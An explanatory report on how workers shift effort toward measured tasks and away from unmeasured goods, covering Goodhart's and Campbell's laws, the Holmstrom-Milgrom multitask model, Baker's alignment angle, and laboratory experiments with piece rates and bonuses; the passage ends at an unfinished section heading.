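# How people shift effort toward what is measured and away from what is not

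## What counts as shifting effort toward a measure

A factory worker earns a fixed amount for every part she finishes, and nobody traces defective parts back to the person who made them. She can spend her time checking parts or making more of them, but only making more raises her pay. If she checks less in order to make more, she has shifted effort toward the measure.

Economists call the factory owner, who wants work done and sets the rewards, the principal, and the worker, who does it, the agent. The measured task is the part of the work on which reward, rank or reputation depends, here the count of finished parts. An unmeasured good is something the principal values that the measure leaves out, such as quality in the factory, or help to colleagues and long-term learning in many other jobs. Effort substitution is moving time, care or attention from an unmeasured good to the measured task.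 A piece rate is pay per unit, and a flat wage is pay that does not depend on output.

Suppose that on a flat wage a worker makes 80 parts a day, 2 of them defective, and that on a piece rate she makes 100, with 25 defective. The owner now pays for 25 percent more parts but gets 75 good ones instead of 78. If only 5 of the 100 were defective, the defect rate would still have doubled, from 2.5 to 5 percent, but the owner would have 95 good parts and would probably be content. Whether effort substitution is harmful therefore depends on how much of the unmeasured good is lost and what it was worth. The worker might also make 100 parts at the old defect rate by working harder, in which case she has substituted nothing. The owner can't distinguish these cases from the count alone.

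### Gaming, worn-out indicators and changes of staff

Three other things can happen when pay starts to follow a number, and people often run them together with effort substitution.

Gaming means raising the measure through acts that do nothing for the goal. The worker might slip rejected parts back into her bin so that they count twice, or hold back Friday's surplus and count it on Monday. *Holding Accountability to Account* (Rothstein 2008), a review of performance incentives in public services and private firms, gives an example from the airlines. From 1987 the US Department of Transportation made them report what share of their flights ran within 15 minutes of schedule. They responded in part by lengthening the scheduled times, so that a flight could take as long as before and still count as on time. This cost them some money, since they typically paid pilots by scheduled hours, but it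 took hardly any attention away from flying, whereas other kinds of gaming use up hours that could have gone into the job.

A measure can also lose its value as an indicator. A high count may have been a decent sign of a skilled worker before the piece rate, but afterwards it may only show that the worker hurried. Other measures are poor indicators from the start, even if nobody shifts effort toward them. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) examined the targets that the US government set for local centres under the Job Training Partnership Act, a programme for people who had trouble finding work. It found that the short-run measures used in the targets were only weakly related to the long-run impact of the training, and sometimes the relation ran the wrong way. It also found that the centres responded to the targets, which is a separate finding,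 since either could have been true without the other.

A piece rate also affects who takes the job. It attracts fast workers and may put off careful ones, who would earn less under it. After a year, the plant could be turning out more defects even though no worker had changed her habits.

Cream-skimming, in which the agent picks the clients who will make the numbers look good, is easy to confuse with this last effect. The training programme was supposed to serve both the people who could benefit from training and the people who needed it most. Rothstein describes how many centres recruited the people who were easiest to place, because funding depended on job placements. This counts as effort substitution because the agents changed what they did at the expense of something the principal wanted. Heckman and colleagues estimate that the efficiency gains or losses from cream-skimming were small.

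This report covers effort substitution, and also gaming when it uses up effort. Indicators that have become less useful over time and changes of staff matter here mainly because a researcher can mistake their effects for a shift in effort.

### Early statements

Worries about measuring public work with numbers are older than any of the famous laws. In a 1938 book on how to evaluate city services, Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon concluded that quantitative measures were mostly inappropriate, because the services had several purposes and nobody could say how to weigh one against another. They were writing about what could be measured, while the sociologist Peter Blau came closer to describing what people do once they are measured.

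Blau's *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955) drew on case studies of a state employment agency and a federal law enforcement agency. The employment agency at first rated its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, which, Rothstein relates, gave them reason to work quickly rather than well. So the agency added seven more indicators, including job referrals, actual placements and the ratio of placements to interviews. It also forbade supervisors to base more than 40 percent of an evaluation on the statistics. Blau thought this combination had solved the problem, though some trouble remained. When a factory laid workers off temporarily and would recall them automatically, interviewers raised their placement figures by pretending to refer the workers to their old jobs. This gaming used up effort, since the sham referrals took working time. The federal agency counted completed cases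 by the month, and its agents turned to their easiest cases near the end of each month.

V. F. Ridgway's article *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* followed in 1956. As summarized by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, it describes employment interviewers who rushed and placed very few applicants, and investigators with a quota of eight cases a month who let urgent but difficult cases wait. These appear to be Blau's two agencies, so they add little independent evidence, and the summary omits the employment agency's fix. A better example is the production managers who tried to set monthly output records and neglected repairs and maintenance. The output was real, but the machines deteriorated.

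Ridgway doubted that adding more measures would solve the problem. With several separate measures, each person has to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A composite, which adds the measures up with fixed weights, removes some of the temptation to neglect one area for another. But a composite that the Air Force used led to antagonism between crews and lower morale, among other problems. Ridgway also held that people are likely to treat even figures gathered purely for information as a definition of what matters in a job. This is close to what later researchers call surrogation, coming to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* describes this point as Ridgway's most quoted.

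In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but reward staff almost entirely for research. Another was an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when an insurer pays them too little but rarely when it pays too much, so the staff learned to pay when in doubt.

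The psychologist Donald Campbell stated the broadest version in 1979, and it covers more than shifting effort. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that the police solve, illustrates both effects. Police can raise it by not recording a citizen's complaint, which corrupts the statistic. They can also offer a suspect a lighter charge if he confesses to other crimes, some of which he may never have committed, which distorts justice as well as the statistic. Neither practice is quite effort substitution. Arrest quotas come closer because, as Rothstein notes, they push officers toward easy arrests and away from patrolling and settling disputes.

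### Goodhart's claim and the claim about effort

People most often call shifting effort toward a measure "Goodhart's law", but the law began as a claim about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart was an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks were adopting monetary targets to control inflation. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one way of adding up the money in an economy) that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income in cash terms. Britain introduced a new system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it troublesome. By 1975 many of the steady relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates chosen as targets.

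That led Goodhart to remark, at a conference in Sydney, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Goodhart's law need not involve effort, as an example in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) shows. Couples buy wedding rings, marry, and often have children, so ring sales in one year may well predict births a year or so later. The correlation is real. But if a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, people marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. It disappears because the policy changed, not because anyone neglected part of a job or divided their time differently between two tasks.

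The reverse can happen too. A school that is held accountable for its mathematics results may take time from music to teach more mathematics. If it teaches the subject honestly, the test remains a sound measure of how much mathematics the children know. But because they now know more mathematics and less music, the score has become a worse guide to their education as a whole, which is why the two claims are easy to confuse.

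The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's popular 1997 wording, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", blurs the distinction further. Both claims may be true, but money statistics from the 1970s are not evidence of how nurses or machinists divide their time, so the claim about effort needs its own support. It also has its own theory, the multitask model, which Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom published in 1991.

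### How a researcher can see neglect

That support is hard to get. If the factory owner had a reliable record of each worker's defects, he could pay for quality as well as quantity, and most of the problem would go away. A workplace's own records therefore tend to omit the work where neglect would show, so somebody has to measure what the principal does not. The principal may also be reluctant to help. Authorities that have set a target often want to show success, and Goodhart observes in *Goodhart's law* that they may hold back when they see someone manipulating the result.

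The agent must not expect the extra measurement to count. If the worker thinks her defects will affect her pay or standing, quality becomes a measured task and she will put effort into it. Even observation with no stakes may change what people do. At the Hawthorne factory in the 1920s, workers under study apparently worked harder whether the researchers made the lights brighter or dimmer.

The usual way to detect a shift is with an audit measure, which researchers or inspectors use to track the neglected good without rewarding the agent for it. In the factory, a researcher could put a hidden mark on each worker's parts, sample the bins before and after the pay rule changes, and give the samples to an inspector who does not know which period each part came from. If the count rises and the sampled quality falls, workers may have shifted effort from quality to quantity.

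Inspections of American nursing homes were close to a pure audit measure, although a home had something to lose by failing one. In 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began to publish each home's record on 15 standards of quality, such as the share of residents with pressure sores. Its inspectors were already checking about 190 items, including hand-washing, to decide whether a home could go on receiving public money. Rothstein reports that homes improved on the 15 published standards while their compliance with the 190 items as a whole declined. Because homes had a reason to pass inspections, the decline is, if anything, stronger evidence that they shifted effort. But Rothstein concedes that more violations need not mean worse care overall, since the 190 items were not weighted. Scandals over the mistreatment of residents had prompted the new scheme, and inspectors may have become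 stricter at the same time.

It is hard to keep a measure secret. In the 1990s the US Postal Service based part of its local managers' bonuses on how fast test letters arrived. An accounting firm posted the letters among the ordinary mail. A clerk in West Virginia spotted the bundle, supervisors warned post offices across the state, and the postmasters hired temporary workers to deliver those letters overnight. The district's score rose, but its ordinary overnight service did not improve. These letters were the measured task itself, since bonuses depended on them, but an audit measure fails in the same way if the people under audit can recognise it.

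An audit that finds no neglect can rule it out only in the work the audit covers. A factory worker whose parts pass inspection may have stopped training a new hire. Null results therefore deserve the same scrutiny as positive ones, both of what the researchers examined and of whether they examined enough of it to detect a modest decline.

Even a good audit measure needs something to compare it with. In 1956 Connecticut cracked down on speeding by automatically suspending licences, and traffic deaths fell by 12 percent in the first year. Campbell examined figures from a longer period and found that the crackdown had followed an unusually high number of deaths, which would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing defects only before and after a change can mislead in the same way.

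In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns workers by lot to the new reward or the old one. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so a large gap that develops later is most likely caused by the reward. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that the gap arose because a piece rate attracts different people, provided that workers don't quit because of their assigned group.

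Researchers often can't assign people's pay at random, but they can sometimes use a natural experiment, which is a change in rules that they did not design and that affects some people but not comparable others. For example, a company might move one plant to piece rates and leave its sister plant alone. The standard way to analyse such a change is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in the unaffected one. Suppose defects rise from 4 to 9 per hundred parts in the plant with the new pay rule, and from 4 to 6 in the other. The estimated effect is 5 minus 2, or 3 extra defects per hundred. This estimate assumes that defects would have changed by the same amount in both plants without the new rule. A batch of bad steel delivered to only one plant would violate that assumption.

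## The economic model of divided effort

Economists used to analyse pay mainly with models in which the agent has one task. The principal can't see how hard the agent works, only a result that also depends on luck. Linking pay more closely to the result makes the agent work harder, but it also makes the agent's income more uncertain, and an agent who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. In the version in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), the best share of each extra dollar of output to pay the agent is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the result, and c″ is how quickly additional effort becomes more burdensome.

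If luck doesn't affect the result, σ² is zero and the formula gives 1. The agent should then keep the full value of everything extra he produces, and the principal can lower his fixed salary to offset this. Few employees have such a contract. Many earn a flat wage even where the employer could count their output accurately, which the one-task model could not explain. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained it with a model in which the agent has several tasks. Pay then affects how the agent divides his attention among them, as well as how hard he works.

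### The worker's choice

The factory worker puts effort e₁ into making parts and effort e₂ into checking them. The owner pays her s + b·e₁, where s is a fixed amount and b is a piece rate. For simplicity, we leave out luck and assume that the count of parts reflects e₁ exactly. Her pay does not depend on e₂.

Her cost of working, C(e₁, e₂), is everything unpleasant about the job minus everything pleasant, expressed in money. It is convex, which means roughly that effort becomes more burdensome the more of it she gives.

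One assumption is that the worker's cost of effort is lowest when both efforts are above zero, so she does some good work without any reward for it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues suggest in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2013) that she may care about her employer or get bored when idle. The owner stands to lose the checking she does without reward. Assuming that nobody works without incentives would hide this problem, although that assumption does no harm in a one-task model. The derivation below follows the paper's two-effort version.

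The other assumption is about the cross term, C₁₂, which is how much a little more effort on output raises the marginal cost of checking (the cost of checking slightly more). If C₁₂ is positive, the two efforts compete. After an hour of rushing, she is tired and behind, so stopping to examine a part is more of a burden. If C₁₂ is negative, doing one makes the other easier. Her response to a given piece rate depends on how the efforts interact in her cost, not on whether quantity and quality are worth more to the owner in combination.

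She chooses e₁ and e₂ to make s + b·e₁ − C(e₁, e₂) as large as possible. At her best choice, a small change in either effort gains her nothing, which gives two conditions:

C₁(e₁, e₂) = b

C₂(e₁, e₂) = 0

C₁ and C₂ are the marginal costs of output effort and of checking. She speeds up until working any faster would be more of a burden than the extra pay is worth. She checks parts until checking more would start to be a burden. The fixed amount s affects whether she takes the job but not how she divides her effort once she is there. On a flat wage, b is zero, so both marginal costs are zero and she works at the level she finds least burdensome.

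Now let the owner raise the piece rate by a small amount db. Both conditions must still hold afterwards, so the changes in her efforts, de₁ and de₂, satisfy

C₁₁·de₁ + C₁₂·de₂ = db

C₁₂·de₁ + C₂₂·de₂ = 0

The lower equation gives de₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂)·de₁. Putting this into the upper one gives

de₁/db = C₂₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

de₂/db = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

Because the cost is convex, C₂₂ and the denominator are both positive. A higher piece rate therefore always raises effort on output, and it lowers effort on checking if C₁₂ is positive. In that case, working faster makes additional checking more tiring, so the worker checks less, which leaves her fresher and able to work faster still.

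The derivation assumes that every extra part earns the same amount. Holmström (2016) points out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that a bonus for reaching a monthly target works differently. A salesperson who has already met the target, or has no hope of meeting it, may hold sales over until next month. Straight-line pay avoids this kind of gaming. He and Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under certain assumptions, it is the best contract when agents can watch results accumulate and adjust their effort.

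### A worked example

Let the worker's cost be

C = ½(e₁ − 1)² + ½(e₂ − 1)² + k(e₁ − 1)(e₂ − 1)

On a flat wage she chooses 1 of each effort, at a cost of zero. The number k is the cross term, and it has to lie between −1 and 1 for the cost to be convex. The two conditions become

(e₁ − 1) + k(e₂ − 1) = b

(e₂ − 1) + k(e₁ − 1) = 0

and their solution is e₁ = 1 + b/(1 − k²) and e₂ = 1 − kb/(1 − k²). With a piece rate of 0.3, the results for three values of k are:

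| Cross term k | Effort on output, e₁ | Effort on checking, e₂ | Cost to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the efforts compete) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0 (they are independent) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.045 |
| −0.5 (each makes the other easier) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

With k at 0.5, her output effort rises by 40 percent and her checking falls by 20 percent. If she had been unable to cut her checking, output effort would have risen by only 30 percent, so a quarter of the increase comes from checking less. With k at −0.5, output effort also rises by 40 percent, but she checks more than before.

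Whether the piece rate was a good idea depends on how much checking is worth. Suppose the owner values the work at e₁ + v·e₂, where v is the value of a unit of checking relative to a unit of output effort. With k at 0.5, the piece rate adds 0.4 in value from output effort and removes 0.2v in value from checking. It also raises the worker's effort cost by 0.06, which counts because the owner must pay her enough to keep her. Wages cancel out because they only move money between the two. The net gain is 0.34 − 0.2v, which is negative when v exceeds 1.7.

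A small piece rate can still be better than a flat wage when v is above 1.7. The net gain from a piece rate b is [b(1 − vk) − ½b²]/(1 − k²), which is largest when b = 1 − vk. With k at 0.5 and v at 1.8, a piece rate of 0.3 does harm, but one of 0.1 does some good. The best piece rate falls to zero only when v reaches 2. An experiment in which a generous bonus ruined quality may therefore have shown only that the bonus was too large.

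### Why a good measure may still deserve no reward

The rule b = 1 − vk is a special case of a formula that Holmstrom and Milgrom derived for an agent with one measured task and one unmeasured good. In the notation used here, the best piece rate is

b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

where B₁ and B₂ are what a little more output effort and a little more checking are worth to the principal. The bottom of the fraction contains the old trade-off with risk. The top is the value of additional output effort minus the value of the checking that disappears along with it. A more accurate count makes σ² smaller and brings the bottom closer to 1, but it leaves the top alone. If the top is zero, no improvement in counting parts can justify paying for them.

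The top can even be negative, in which case the owner should in principle charge the worker for each part she makes. But she could then hide or scrap parts without losing anything, so in practice his best piece rate is zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the flat wage by assuming that the agent has one pool of attention and doesn't mind how it is divided. For example, a builder renovating a house will willingly work some number of hours without a bonus. The homeowner can easily measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. With a fixed price, the builder is content to divide those hours as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends all the hours on speed. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail,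 the fixed price is best. This holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, so it doesn't depend on the old explanation for weak incentives.

The sudden switch comes from assuming that the two efforts are perfect substitutes, and real builders presumably respond more gradually. Still, the argument fits a contrast that puzzled Holmstrom and Milgrom. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion, but contracts for home renovation rarely do, even though renovation delays are common and very disruptive. They suggest that commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, so any deadline would lapse.

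Fast food shows a similar contrast. At the time, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept what remained, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Sales are presumably equally easy to count in both kinds of restaurant. In the multitask model, the difference in incentives comes from who owns the long-run value of the business, which is hard to measure. A franchisee owns it, and so needs a strong reward for current sales to balance the incentive to build that value. A hired manager doesn't own it, so a large sales bonus would draw attention away from it. This is evidence about the contracts firms choose, but it doesn't show what would happen to a company-owned restaurant if its manager went on commission.

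Holmström describes two ways to get more of something that is hard to measure, such as quality. The principal can reward whatever poor measure of it exists, such as customer feedback, even though unhappy customers complain more readily than happy ones give praise. Or the principal can reduce the reward for the competing task, such as producing quantity, so that the agent loses less by doing less of it. When both tasks matter and draw on the same pool of attention, the two rewards have to be equally strong, so a poor measure of quality also limits the reward for quantity. If quality cannot be measured at all, neither task should carry a reward.

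### Changing the job instead of the pay

An employer can also change which tasks a job includes. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer with two identical workers and many small tasks, some easier to measure than others. They find that the employer should make only one worker responsible for each task, because rewarding two people for the same task exposes both to errors in measuring it, and should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into the other. The worker with the easily measured tasks then gets strong incentives and has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. The other worker gets weaker incentives and less work.

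A school might have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-order thinking. A factory could pay machine operators piece rates and hire a mechanic on a flat wage to maintain the machines, though an operator could still run a machine too hard. This solution doesn't work for speed and care in making a single part, because whoever makes the part can always hurry. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge this, and they call their treatment a first pass that exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work. If the tasks are large, sharing the load evenly may matter more than sorting tasks by how easy they are to measure.

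An employer can also forbid competing activities. Many offices ban personal telephone calls, partly because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit. Salespeople on commission need such rules less than officials on a fixed salary, because they lose income when they spend time on private business. The rigid rules of bureaucracies may therefore be a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure.

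### Baker's angle between the measure and the goal

So far the measure has captured one kind of effort exactly and ignored the other, but many measures capture a mixture. A garage's profit from authorised repairs, for example, rises when mechanics do good work, but also when they persuade customers to buy repairs they don't need. In a 1992 article, *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, the economist George Baker considered measures of this sort, which lead an agent who faces varying circumstances to work hard in the wrong ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their model covers this case if effort in each set of circumstances counts as a separate task.

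Later papers express the idea geometrically. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit the basic version to Feltham and Xie (1994). Leaving out luck, the value of the agent's work is f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ and the measure is g₁e₁ + g₂e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the amounts of two kinds of effort. The pairs (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) can be drawn as arrows on a graph with one kind of effort on each axis. The f arrow points in the direction that raises value fastest, and the g arrow points in the direction that raises the measure fastest.

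If the agent's cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂², a bonus of b per point on the measure leads the agent to choose e₁ = bg₁ and e₂ = bg₂. The agent moves along the g arrow, and a larger bonus only pushes the agent farther in the same direction. The bonus that produces the most value after effort costs is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²) = (|f|/|g|)·cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths is a matter of scale: if a little effort earns a great many points, each point should be worth little. The cosine captures alignment. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case the best bonus is zero.

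The angle is 45 degrees in both of the following cases. If both efforts are valuable but only e₁ affects the measure, the best bonus is 1, and it yields half of the surplus that would be possible if the principal could choose the efforts directly. If only e₁ is valuable but both efforts raise the measure, e₂ is pure gaming. The best bonus is then ½, because a higher one would pay for too much gaming, and it again yields half of the possible surplus. In general, the share is the square of the angle's cosine, so at 60 degrees it is a quarter.

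Unlike in the factory example, the agent's efforts don't compete here, because the cost function has no cross term. Gibbons warns that this assumption rules out a potentially important case. Both efforts also start at zero, so a bonus on e₁ alone fails to produce any e₂ but does not reduce it. A measure can therefore be badly distorted without causing effort substitution, and finding no decline in the unmeasured good does not show that the measure was a good one.

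The angle also shows why a high correlation with value doesn't make a measure worth rewarding. Gibbons, who credits the point to Baker, uses the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, which the manager doesn't control, so they may be closely correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them has reason to neglect the long run.

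*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and the risk it imposes on the agent. Reducing one often means accepting more of the other. Employees tend to like measures they can control, such as costs, but Holmström observes that these are often partial and so poorly aligned with the value employees create. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), a study of bonus contracts for managers of car dealerships, reports that firms appeared to base the main bonus on the best measure available, judged by risk, distortion and ease of manipulation. They appeared to use other measures to balance the incentives it created.

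### Rewards that come later

The basic model covers a single round of work and pay. In a longer relationship, the principal may notice good work that no contract could specify and reward it later with a bonus, a promotion or continued employment. At Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's opinion of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability.

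Since no court will enforce such a promise, the worker has to believe that the employer will keep it. In Gibbons's model, both sides can see the worker's contribution, and the worker will stop cooperating if the employer ever breaks the promise. The employer will therefore pay as long as the bonus is no larger than the present value of the future profits from the relationship. If a worker brings in $1,000 a year in profit and the employer discounts the future at 10 percent a year, those profits are worth $10,000 today, and the worker can believe any promised bonus up to that amount. At a discount rate of 50 percent, the limit is $2,000. An employer who is in financial trouble or expects the worker to leave soon can credibly promise much less.

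Hong and colleagues point out that in most earlier studies the agents knew that the principal could observe the unrewarded part of the work, and the two sides had a long-term relationship. Agents who kept up quality under those conditions may have been protecting their future pay, which complicates any test of the multitask model.

### Conditions that later evidence can test

The model implies that effort substitution should be substantial when all of the following hold.

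1. The efforts compete for a shared limit, such as time, energy or attention. Where one task makes the other easier, a reward for one should raise both.

2. The principal does not observe the neglected good, and the agent knows this, as in the factory where nobody traces defects.

3. The incentive is strong. In the worked example with k at 0.5, a piece rate of 0.03 instead of 0.3 would reduce checking by only 2 percent, and a small study could easily miss that. The exception is the builder with a single pool of attention, who responds fully to any bonus at all.

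4. Unpaid motivation does not fill the gap. Ordinary conscientiousness isn't enough to prevent a decline, because it is already part of the level from which effort falls. The worker would need to feel strongly about departing from her usual standard. If such departures bothered her four times as much (a coefficient of 2 instead of ½ on the checking term), the piece rate of 0.3 would lower her checking to 0.96 instead of 0.8. Her concern for quality might also grow when the piece rate arrives, and in a separate signalling model a piece rate can itself raise quality.

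5. The agent has slack to reallocate. Someone on a machine-paced line may have no choice to make, and someone who already does no unpaid checking has none to give up. Hong and colleagues show that a new bonus should also have less effect on workers who already earn a piece rate, provided that marginal costs rise more and more steeply, and sufficiently so for output. The worked example lacks this feature: raising the piece rate from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce checking by another 0.2.

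6. The relationship gives no later reward for the neglected good. This is more likely with temporary staff and one-off jobs than with employees who expect to stay and whose supervisors know their work.

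## Laboratory experiments with paid tasks

An experimenter can quickly create most of these conditions in a laboratory. She decides which work earns money, what each participant sees, and whether two participants will deal with each other again. She can also record the neglected work exactly, which a factory owner can't do. Economists have used two experimental designs.

In a chosen-effort experiment, participants pick a number, say from 1 to 10, to represent effort instead of doing actual work. A schedule shows how much money each number will cost them, and higher numbers earn more for whoever plays the employer. Because the experimenter wrote the schedule, she knows what a participant who cares only about money would pick, and can use any departure from that to learn about other motives or mistakes. But the schedule also determines how much the two tasks compete, so this design can't show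 whether rushing makes checking harder.

In a real-effort experiment, participants add up numbers or move sliders on a screen for a few minutes. Some enjoy the task and some dislike handing in wrong answers, so researchers can observe motivation other than pay. The drawback is that they don't know how burdensome each participant finds the work.

### Effort as a number

In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model* (2004), Fehr and Schmidt reported what was, to their knowledge, the first experiment on the multitask problem. Students in Munich played principals and agents. Each agent chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, which can be thought of as quantity and quality. The principal's gross profit was ten times the product of the two efforts, so 10 on both tasks earned 1,000, while 10 on one and 1 on the other earned 100. The agent paid 5 per unit for the first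 10 units of total effort and 10 per unit after that. Both players saw both efforts, but a contract could reward only quantity.

The principal could offer a fixed wage plus either a piece rate on quantity or an announced bonus that she was free not to pay. If everyone cared only about money, the piece rate would be the better contract for her. The agent would do the minimum on quality, and the best piece rate would leave her with 40. Under the bonus contract, she would not pay the bonus. The agent would expect this and do the minimum on both tasks, leaving her with nothing.

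The experiment had three sessions of 20 to 24 students. They played ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time so that nobody could build a reputation, and the principals made 330 offers in all. Much as the theory predicts, almost all agents on a piece rate concentrated on quantity and disregarded quality. The bonus contracts did far better than predicted. Many agents worked hard on both tasks, many principals then paid them substantial bonuses, and most principals offered this contract. But a significant fraction of agents under it took the fixed wage and did the minimum, even though bonuses were large enough on average to make hard work profitable.

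The piece-rate result is weaker evidence of effort substitution than it appears, because quality always cost the agent money, so a selfish agent would have chosen the minimum with or without a piece rate. No principal offered a flat wage with no bonus, which would have been the natural comparison. The principals also chose the contracts themselves, so some agents may have taken a piece rate as a sign that the principal was not generous. The bonus result is more useful because it suggests that a principal who can see the unrewarded task, and is free to reward it afterwards, can often get even a stranger to do it. Paying generously in advance worked less well. Some principals added a high fixed wage to the piece rate, but too few agents responded with higher quality to make it worthwhile.

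Nuño-Ledesma (2025), in *Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts*, had a computer play the principal so that fairness would not affect the results. The experiment tested how the strength of pay interacts with the angle between the measure and the goal, which the previous section described. It divided 88 students into two groups, one with an angle of 17.1 degrees and the other with an angle of 70.8 degrees. In the 70.8-degree group, activity B contributed about seven times as much to quality as activity A, but A counted five times as much as B in the measure.

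Each student chose two effort numbers between 0 and 60 in each of 32 rounds. For half of the rounds, the piece rate was the best one for their group's angle. For the other half, students received the other group's rate, which was too low for those with the narrow angle and too high for those with the wide angle. The higher rate was nearly three times the lower one.

The students' choices were close to the predictions. With the wide angle, strong pay raised effort on both activities, but quality rose too little to cover the extra cost, so the principal's profit fell. With the narrow angle, weak pay reduced profit by less than the model predicts, because students worked harder than their pay justified. Their net earnings did not fall significantly. Nuño-Ledesma suggests that weak incentives may be so common in practice because setting them too low reduces profit only slightly when the measure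 is good.

Strong pay did harm because the principal paid a lot for effort that was mostly of the wrong kind. It didn't cause effort substitution because, as in Baker's version of the model, the two efforts didn't compete.

Two angles are too few to show where the harm begins, but we can calculate that point from the model. If we leave out risk, a piece rate is worse than none once it is more than twice the best rate. The best rate is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so it falls as the angle widens. The strong rate, which is ideal at 17.1 degrees, is therefore too high at any wider angle, but it is still better than no piece rate until the angle reaches about 61 degrees.

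### Adding numbers for ten cents

Rubin, Samek and Sheremeta (2016), in *Loss Aversion and the Quantity-Quality Tradeoff*, gave 287 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison five minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand. Every answer earned 10 cents, right or wrong. A correct answer also earned a bonus, which ranged from nothing to $3 depending on the group. The submit button appeared only after five seconds on each problem, so a student who entered random numbers as fast as possible could make $6.

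| Bonus per correct answer | Answers submitted | Correct answers | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | 31.4 | 5.5 | 70% |
| $0.05 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 54% |
| $0.25 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 31% |
| $0.50 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 33% |
| $1.00 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 18% |
| $3.00 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 16% |

Students without a bonus submitted more than twice as many answers as students with a large bonus, but got about half as many right. Later in the session, all the students did the same kind of sums and earned money only for correct answers. The median student then solved 6 in two and a half minutes, a pace of 12 in five minutes, so lack of skill doesn't explain the earlier results.

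Raising the bonus from 25 cents to $3 added only about one correct answer. Students with mid-sized bonuses made more mistakes but also worked faster. Rubin and colleagues found that many of their wrong answers were within 20 of the right one, which suggests that the students were estimating quickly rather than typing at random. A small bonus for accuracy would have been worthwhile for someone buying correct sums. By the figures in the table, total pay per correct answer was 57 cents with no bonus, 37 cents with the 5-cent bonus, and over $3 with the largest.

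Many students also resisted the incentive. With no bonus, accuracy earned nothing, yet 24 percent of students worked carefully throughout, meaning that they either solved each problem or spent at least ten seconds on it. The average student in that group collected about $3.14 of the possible $6. Rubin and colleagues point out that some people may just like adding numbers. If people did only what earned money, the error rate would have been close to 100 percent, but it was 70 percent.

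The experiment also tested whether loss-averse people, who weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, handle the trade-off differently. The reasoning was that submitting an answer earns a certain 10 cents, while spending time on getting it right is a gamble. To measure this aversion, the students were asked whether they would accept each of a series of bets in which they could lose money. Among those with no accuracy bonus, each additional bet a student refused went with 2.3 more submitted answers and about 0.6 fewer correct ones. With bonuses of 25 cents or more, both associations nearly vanished.

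This pattern is a little odd, because without a bonus accuracy has no payoff. There is no gamble to take, and a student who cared only about money should have raced regardless of loss aversion. Loss aversion presumably affected students who were inclined to do careful work for free and who differed in how much they minded giving up a sure 10 cents to do it. Researchers also cannot assign loss aversion at random, so it may stand in for some other trait, although measures of risk aversion, dislike of ambiguity and overconfidence did not predict how many answers students submitted.

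### Prizes, charity and applause

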